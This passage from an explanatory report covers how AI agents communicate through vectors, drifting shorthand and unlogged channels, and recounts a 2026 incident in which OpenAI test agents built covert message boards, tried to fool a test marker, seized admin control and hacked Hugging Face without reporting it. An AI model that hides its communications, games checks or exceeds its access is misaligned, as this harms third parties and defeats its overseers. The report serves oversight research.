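| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

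On the competition problems, more than half the gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. The tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, and the benefit of correct content was statistically clear only for the smaller model. Even so, an observer who sees agents exchanging large caches shouldn't assume they are passing on detailed plans.

### Which models can exchange vectors

Models must be compatible to share a cache. LatentMAS requires agents whose layers have the same shape. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixes the caches of models of different sizes without training, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and the tested models all tokenized text the same way.

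Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. Qwen3 splits "The unbelievable result." into four tokens and Ministral-3 splits it into six, so the third token is "result" in Qwen3 and "iev" in Ministral-3. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, match tokens by the character at which each one ends. They added this step to an earlier method, and accuracy on school mathematics problems passed from a Qwen model to a Llama model rose from 0.5 to 43.2 percent.

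The complete cache-transfer method reached 55.1 percent, but the Llama model scored 85.7 percent when it read the problems as text. Across all pairs of models and question-answering benchmarks, text did better in 47 of 54 comparisons. On a test of group decisions, accuracy was about equal, at 30.6 percent with caches and 29.2 percent with text. The main advantage of transferring caches was speed. For a context of 32,000 tokens, one transfer was 10.7 times as fast as having the receiver process the text.

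Vectors did better than text in a test where each model held only part of the evidence. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a translator that uses both models' caches to determine what to add to the receiver's. Across 45 combinations of models and benchmarks, it averaged 52.4 points, compared with 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast. Text scored higher on one of the five benchmarks, a set of science questions.

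All these methods need access to the models' internal states. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 such methods, points out that the release of open-weight models has made this access routine. Customers who use a closed model through an online service normally receive only its outputs, so agents built that way will usually exchange text. The company that runs the model has no such restriction. The evidence comes mostly from small models, with at most 14 billion parameters in the Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS experiments, and doesn't show how much the largest models would gain.

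Components can also put vectors into a common store, which the survey by Wang and colleagues calls soft memory. An early example is *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), which connects the modules of a neural network this way. It borrows the idea of a global workspace from cognitive science. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes a global workspace as a common space of fixed capacity through which modules of the brain share information, with attention controlling what enters it. The design resembles a small blackboard, but it holds only numbers, which people can't read as they would text.

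### When the wording drifts

Keeping communication in text doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. Suppose a developer trains the kitchen robot's components together, with a reward of 1 for a clean table and a penalty of 0.01 for each token they write. If they clean the table using a seven-token instruction such as "Fetch the cloth from the oven door", they get a total reward of 0.93. If they learn to use the two-token code "c4" for the same instruction, they get 0.98. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person understands "c4", so training favours the code.

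Drift can occur even without a penalty for message length. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) trained two agents on human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then had them negotiate with each other to learn to get better deals. When both agents kept learning, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers updated only one.

Lee, Cho and Kiela measured this more directly in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded the pair for good German, and the intermediate English drifted. The researchers measured the drift by comparing the first agent's English with human translations of the same sentences. The drift was smaller when training also rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene and to which a separate language model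 assigned high probability.

These agents were much smaller than current ones, and they learned directly from each other's success. Today's agents usually run on models that don't change during a task, but they can still develop a convention within a run because each one reads what the others wrote. If the planner writes "OD = oven door" once and the other components copy "OD", a person who reads only the last fifty lines, and not the whole file, may not know what "OD" means.

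There are several ways to measure legibility, and each can miss something:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Similarity to what a person would have written | Clear entries in unusual words |
| Probability according to a model trained on ordinary text | Ordinary words used with private meanings |
| A language model's rating of how easy the text is to follow | Text that a model can follow but people can't |
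| How well a new reader predicts the next action | Habits that make the action easy to guess |

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses ratings by a language model. For a shared log, the most useful test is probably to have people predict the next action, because the experimenter can compare their accuracy with how well the components understand the entries. If the robot goes to the right place in 19 of 20 runs, but people who read the same entries can name that place in only 8, the entries contain information that people can't extract. The experimenter should move the cloth at random between runs so that neither the robot nor the readers can succeed by habit.

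Text with an ordinary meaning can also carry a hidden message, so a log that scores well on all four measures may still be incomplete.

### Places that nobody records

Anything that one component can change and another can observe can carry a message between them. The shared log is only one such place:

| Place | How it could carry a message | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A working file | The planner writes the cloth's location in a settings file that another component reads | Every change to the file, and who read it |
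| A software cache | One agent saves a search result and another loads it | Writes to the cache and reads from it |
| An outside website | One agent posts a note on a public page and another fetches it | Network requests, including their contents |
| The kitchen | The robot leaves a drawer open, and the camera model reports this to another system | Camera images and the robot's movements |

Agents can communicate outside the readable log without trying to hide anything. At Thoughtworks, agents followed one another's plans because the engineers happened to keep the plans with the code. In Galanis's trading experiment, prices conveyed clues that the traders had not put in their comments. The message boards that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 raised two problems: messages were abbreviated, and they were spread over more than one board.

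Missing messages are hard to notice because the log can be consistent without them. Numbering the entries reveals deletions, but not messages that components sent elsewhere. Coverage is also difficult to calculate. If components exchange 100 messages and log 60 of them, coverage is 60 percent, but an observer who has only the log doesn't know the total.

An experimenter can sometimes detect a channel outside the log from the robot's behaviour. Suppose the experimenter hides a cloth in one of four places at random in each of 20 trials, only the camera model can see it, and the log doesn't mention its location. If the log is the planner's only source of information, the data-processing inequality implies that the planner can't do better than chance, which is 5 correct choices on average. If it chooses correctly 15 times, it almost certainly learned the location some other way, because the probability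 of doing at least that well by luck is about four in a million.

This test does not identify the channel, and it works only for facts the experimenter has thought to vary. An operator can reduce the number of possible channels by giving each agent access only to the files and sites its job requires, and the operating software can record activity there. But access restrictions may prevent useful cooperation. The Thoughtworks agents, for example, needed details of each other's unfinished work.

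### Turning vectors back into language

If agents exchange caches, an operator might save those caches and translate them later. Storage alone would require a lot of space. For a model with 36 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, the cache for a thousand tokens would take up about 147 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text.

Translating the vectors into text is a harder problem, and researchers have tested it very little. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent produces vectors for the next agent and also writes a text response based on the same prompt and incoming cache. The text goes only to the person inspecting the system. It is a second response to the same material, so although it can look like a translation, the vectors could contain something different.

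In one example, a doll costs as much as three five-dollar action figures. The refiner's debug text wrongly added the price of a toy car, and the solver made the same mistake, giving a total of $54 instead of $50. Zou and colleagues checked 100 such cases by hand:

| Debug text | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77 | 2 |
| Contains an error | 3 | 18 |

The debug text would have been a good warning that an answer was wrong. It is weaker evidence of what the vectors contain, because a hard problem could cause separate errors in the text and the vectors. A stronger test would alter the vectors and check whether the text changed accordingly, but debug text written alongside the vectors would not change with them. The cases were also school mathematics problems, where agents had no reason to conceal anything.

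Yun and colleagues come closer to translation. In one demonstration, the sender processes a mathematics question and passes on its cache, and the receiver has to restate the question without seeing the text. The researchers measure how much of the wording it recovers in the right order. An auditor could likewise ask a copy of the receiver what a cache contains. However, the demonstration covers only one question. It also recovers only what the sender read, while an auditor would also want to know what the sender concluded and couldn't be sure that the receiver reported it accurately.

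### Whether to keep the text

*Beyond Text-Passing* makes the engineering case against relying on text alone. It proposes keeping shared facts in defined fields, in a *typed shared state* that also records dependencies. Software could then list every decision that depended on the cloth's location, whereas a person with a text log would have to find them by reading. The proposal also gives agents a common budget so that software can decide between competing requests for resources.

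Typed state would probably be easier to audit than prose for the facts its fields cover, but it leaves out whatever the designer didn't anticipate. The proposal's criticism of text also doesn't support exchanging vectors, which have neither readable sentences nor fields that software can check against a rule.

The safety case for text is that people can read it without special tools. Liu's survey describes this as essential for debugging, safety review and checking a system's alignment. Korbak and colleagues also argued that a transformer must write out its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, but that argument assumes that words are its only way to carry intermediate results forward. LatentMAS removes that limit by linking passes with vectors. If a model can perform 100 successive steps in one pass, 40 linked passes allow 4,000 steps without any written text. Agents can also share the facts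 they need from one another without writing them in the log.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models could protect sensitive content by exchanging caches instead of explicit text. This might reduce the kind of exposure that AgentLeak found in agents' messages, but auditors would also find it harder to learn what the agents had shared.

Replacing readable text with vectors would bring a large gain in speed and usually a modest gain in accuracy, but it would remove a safeguard that people can already use. That safeguard is imperfect because text can mislead, as the explanations in *Trilemma* did. The exchange may still be worthwhile for low-risk work whose final result is easy to check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. For agents that can spend money, change important files or contact outsiders, the tests of decoding the vectors are too limited to justify giving up the text.

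Liu describes a compromise in which agents use vectors for intermediate messages and text for final answers and justifications. This keeps the text that users need but leaves no readable record of the exchanges an investigator would want after a failure. Running a debug mode all the time would restore some of that record, but each agent would again have to write the text that LatentMAS was designed to avoid. An operator could avoid most of this extra writing by turning the mode on for a random tenth of runs. This might reveal a common fault, but nine out of ten rare faults would occur in runs with no text record of the agents' intermediate messages.

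## The message boards OpenAI's agents built in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had built inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 took part in the attack. The board was a shared log in ordinary but heavily abbreviated English. OpenAI's security leaders did not recognise its importance in time to prevent the attack.

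On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and its response. Three outside researchers, who had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, published their own account the same day. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents coordinated and how hard it was to find this out.

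### From one note to a message board

The agents in the attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off environment without direct internet access. But the containers all fetched software packages from the same internal store, which ran on a program called Artifactory. One agent could therefore change the store and another could observe the change.

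Agents had been leaving messages there since May. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and add their own.

OpenAI thinks the behaviour came from training. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and some kept doing so in settings where the tool was switched off. An agent would write a note into a shared system as a memory aid or a test, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose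 sharply.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts the first request on the board |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the board and other cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents brings the store down, and responders replace it, which erases the board |
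| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its tests |
| July 8 | Agents build new boards in the replacement store |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A new security alert goes off at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack |

People at OpenAI had thus noticed the board twice before the store failed. On June 27, responders worked out that an ExploitGym run was using the store as an improvised message board. They replaced the store a week later while dealing with a security breach, removing a shared password and blocking the routes that agents had used to gain control. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at that point that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

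Erasing the messages did not stop agents from communicating, because the main model had trained while the earlier board was in use. Within about a day of the restart, agents found another way to post, writing their messages as folder names.

From July 11 to 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

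### A message that other agents could read

The agent that started the main board later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and it posted this:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The letters "zz" put the message near the top of the list, because the agents' usual tool sorted folder names in reverse alphabetical order. "HELP" is the type of message, and "PHASEONE" is the writer's task. "ARV010841" is the flaw the agent had to use. "NO_CONSUMER" means that no other part of the program uses the output the flaw affects, so the agent could gain nothing from the flaw. The last two words are a request for ideas.

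A person can decode this only after reading the agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues thought other agents might struggle with it too, but agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. The researchers suggest that the agents shared the necessary context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Earlier experiments had produced language drift by training agents together, whereas these agents developed a compressed style within hours, under a limit on message length.

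The investigators first mistook "PHASEONE" for a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was part of an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts. Until then, they were also unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one consistent agent.

### Dividing the work without a controller

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

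In LbMAS, the blackboard system for exam questions, a control unit chose which agent acted next. OpenAI's agents had no such software, but one of them became a coordinator. This agent, called PHASEONE[big] in the published account, introduced itself about ten hours after the board opened and asked for notes. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its findings as an encoded file, split over several messages. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received one often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

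By contrast, when Cursor's agents of equal rank worked on a browser, none of them took on the hard parts. The research model's training for persistence and collaboration may partly explain the difference. The agents on the board also shared a problem, since a general way to pass the test would have helped every agent with an impossible task.

The investigators sorted the messages by type, mainly from their opening words:

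| Type of message | Number, July 7–13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The share of messages counted as coordination is probably too low, because assignments that opened like replies were counted as replies. Even so, in most messages, agents told one another what they knew.

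The agents had the usual problems of a team sharing files, and they invented remedies much like the standard ones. They called the one agent allowed to change something its *owner*. They wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared from the store and its owner, agent B, did not respond. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write the file. D looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The countdown worked like a lock that expires after a set time. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

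The same conventions failed in other cases. One agent announced a riskier plan and said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody answered, and it went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. Nothing enforced these conventions, so they worked only when agents read the messages in time and chose to comply.

Agents could also restrain one another with a veto. One agent found the login details for an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied. Both agents were probably taking part in the wider hacking at the time.

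### Mailboxes and signatures

By the evening of July 9, a list of everything at the top level of the board took up 14 megabytes, so an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, and announced it on the board. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. Other agents left messages in its mailbox, and the practice spread. One agent that copied the idea reasoned that its mailbox might be much shorter than the full list. A mailbox gives an agent less to read, but it can leave out news that the agent needs.

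The board had no reliable author field, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing their messages digitally. In this method, the writer publishes one key and keeps a second key secret, and others use the published key to check that the holder of the secret key wrote the message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

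Valid signatures show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is or whether the messages are true. They protect only readers who check them, and Wijk and colleagues found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The board's contents outlasted the agents that wrote them. A later group of agents found the board after July 13 and learned from its messages to sign their own. OpenAI reports a more serious case on July 19, when agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. As far as the published accounts show, these agents had never run at the same time as the earlier ones.

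### A false belief about the marker

Within hours of the board's opening, agents had worked out how to produce ExploitGym's expected answers without solving the tasks. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that the automatic marker would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the answers.

OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack consisted of attempts to deceive this check. The attack grew out of the search for information about how the marker worked.

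The claim came from a single source, however many agents relied on it, just as the mistaken report that vinegar was water came from one camera entry. PHASEONE10841 certainly repeated the claim on the board when it warned its successor about the strict marker. But agents could also read the paper directly, so it isn't clear how much of the error came from sharing a log.

Agents did correct other mistakes when they saw new evidence. On July 9, one reported that its container had crashed and restarted. Others blamed a lack of memory, then dropped that explanation as agents reported crashes without heavy memory use. Another agent predicted when the next wave of crashes would come, and others later pointed out that the prediction had been wrong. Corrections did not always come in time, and on July 11 another false forecast persuaded several agents to rush their experiments. The larger error may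 have persisted because the marker ran only after an agent had finished and shut down, whereas agents could observe crashes directly.

Agents close to the end of their budgets ran experiments to learn about the marker, even though this risked failing their own tasks. The results stayed on the board for others to use. Agents sometimes pressed each other to run these experiments. A recruiter told one reluctant agent that it had nothing left to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds. An agent working alone gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run, so only a group could benefit from such experiments.

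Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But by July 13 the agents had not found a general way to fool the marker. The researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much only distracted them, and they had no comparison group without a message board.

The speed of the attack is clearer evidence of what the board made possible. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another agent posted instructions for repeating it. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. By that afternoon,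 about 60 percent of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

### Reading 1.2 million entries

The agents had left a detailed record, but nobody could simply read it. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of the store held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these began with "zz", and most were fragments of larger files that agents had split up to fit the length limit. From these, Wijk and colleagues reassembled about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 messages. The message count matches the first three rows of the table above, and including the other two types would raise it to about 70,000. The researchers could decode 4,489 of the reassembled files and opened far fewer.

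Reading 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, and most would mean little without the context in the transcripts. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and many were several million tokens long. If they averaged only one million tokens, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

The first set of transcripts was also far from complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it later looked in this set for the writers of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, it could find the writer of only a quarter of them. It then supplied another set, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board.

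To measure the coverage of the combined set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI agent look for the step in a transcript that produced each one:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the step | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the step | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They conclude that their transcripts include the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity and contain a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. Most of the missing steps were from transcripts that ended early or lost a section when a container restarted. With a sample of 100, the 95 percent Wilson confidence intervals are 95 to 100 percent for the agents and 86 to 97 percent for the steps.

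The test sampled messages only from the main board, so it can't detect messages sent elsewhere. Agents also posted in other parts of the store, on an outside service and in Hugging Face datasets. Wijk and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that the main board held at least 95 percent of the agents' messages within the store, which they thought plausible but did not check carefully. If the estimate is right and the transcripts cover the store's other messages equally well, the transcripts contain the originating step for roughly nine in ten messages sent through the store.

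Few operators could expect coverage this good. The investigators could estimate it only because they had two separate records, the board and the transcripts, to check against each other. OpenAI also helped them search the other 18.8 million items, which did not appear to contain deliberate messages.

The transcripts gave no times for individual steps, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds. However, most of these tests fell where known times were close together. Where they were far apart, an estimate could be hours off, and the largest error in the test was about nine hours. This makes it harder to establish which agent had an idea first, because two agents may have posted it only minutes apart.

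### An investigator from among the suspects

Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they read selected passages themselves. The agents classified messages, searched transcripts and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. AI readers had already done poorly at finding the decisive error in much shorter logs. The agents in this study made mistakes too, and people were slow to notice them.

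One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reports were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. The agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, which the investigators learned only on their third visit.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so a person who relied on its summaries would have formed too favourable a picture. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the plan.

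Sol was itself the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They noted that reading so many transcripts of agents working together against the rules might have made Sol more likely to side with the agents. A second model from another developer could have repeated part of the analysis, and disagreements between the two would have shown people what to check. This would not have revealed errors that both models made.

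The two published accounts differ even on simple facts, such as how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on July 10. OpenAI says 14, while Wijk and colleagues say two. They may have counted differently, but neither report explains the gap.

### What the reasoning added to the messages

The messages show in detail what agents asked for, offered and achieved, but reveal much less about whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. The agents' private reasoning often made this clear. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues never saw an agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

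The agents' reasoning also showed how rarely they considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking, which the board alone could not have shown. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

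A chain of thought can omit what influenced a decision, so these passages don't prove why the agents acted. The two accounts disagree on exactly this point. OpenAI describes the intrusion mainly as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most agents were looking for information about the marker. They had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

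| Reason that the agent's reasoning expressed | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the marker, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents expressed several reasons. When Sol had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the marker for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely. They also point out that an agent could want old records to learn about the marker, so both explanations fit many of the same agents. The investigators were much more confident about what happened at Hugging Face, which they could often establish to the minute, than about why it happened.

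### The delay, and OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI connected its agents with an attack 69 days after the first note, on May 12, and 23 days after the alert that led responders to the board. Its own systems held the evidence for most of that time. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly where its staff used models for programming, and it paid less attention to its research tests. The July 19 alert came from unusual activity on the store's accounts. The link to Hugging Face became clear only after responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

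OpenAI claims that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident and improving its detection of the same behaviour. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every run would have paged the team in time too. A better test is whether the monitors detect the next unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour without too many false alarms.

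Detection would also not have been enough. On June 27, responders had an alert, traced it to the right test and identified the board, yet the test went on. A page on July 9 or 10 could have met the same response. Some of OpenAI's other changes deal with this more directly:

| Change | Rule or goal |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitor the chain of thought in all work where a model has tools, including training and tests |
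| Speed | Notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces something |
| Severe alerts | Page staff at any hour, with the option to end the experiment |
| Unclear alerts | Pause the activity if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| No answer | Build software that ends a test when nobody responds |
| Escalation | Define in advance how to respond to behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents |

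The rule for unclear alerts might have changed the outcome in June, because it makes a pause the default when people don't understand what they have found. It will also interrupt work often if false alarms are common, and staff under pressure to finish a test may be too quick to call an alarm false. Several of these measures were still goals when OpenAI published them.

Monitoring models' reasoning depends on them continuing to write down their plans, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Other checks don't depend on written plans. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviewed agents' actions before they ran would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. A simpler check would have been to watch the store itself for activity that few legitimate tasks require, such as creating thousands of folders with names that begin with "zz".

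### What the investigation left out

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until July 19. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's response and the origin of the behaviour in training. As a result, only OpenAI's own report explains why its staff underestimated the board. OpenAI describes the missed signals candidly there, but it has an interest in how the public understands its mistakes, and the outside researchers did not check its explanation.

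OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the researchers' report. The private version contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI let the researchers publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained the research model and how the container restarts worked, citing its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they mark.

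The outside investigators accepted no payment other than the free credits. But they acknowledge that their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their claims, but readers have to trust them because nobody outside OpenAI can compare the paraphrases with the originals. Their access was still valuable, since OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, and the later visits changed their findings substantially.

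The investigators could show that agents read a message and then changed course, but not how many would have joined the attack without it. This may be the largest gap in the evidence, and one that more documents could not fill. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and encrypted its files, so the investigators could not replay the days before the attack with the coordinator's assignments deleted, or with the first report of a way into Hugging Face missing from the board.
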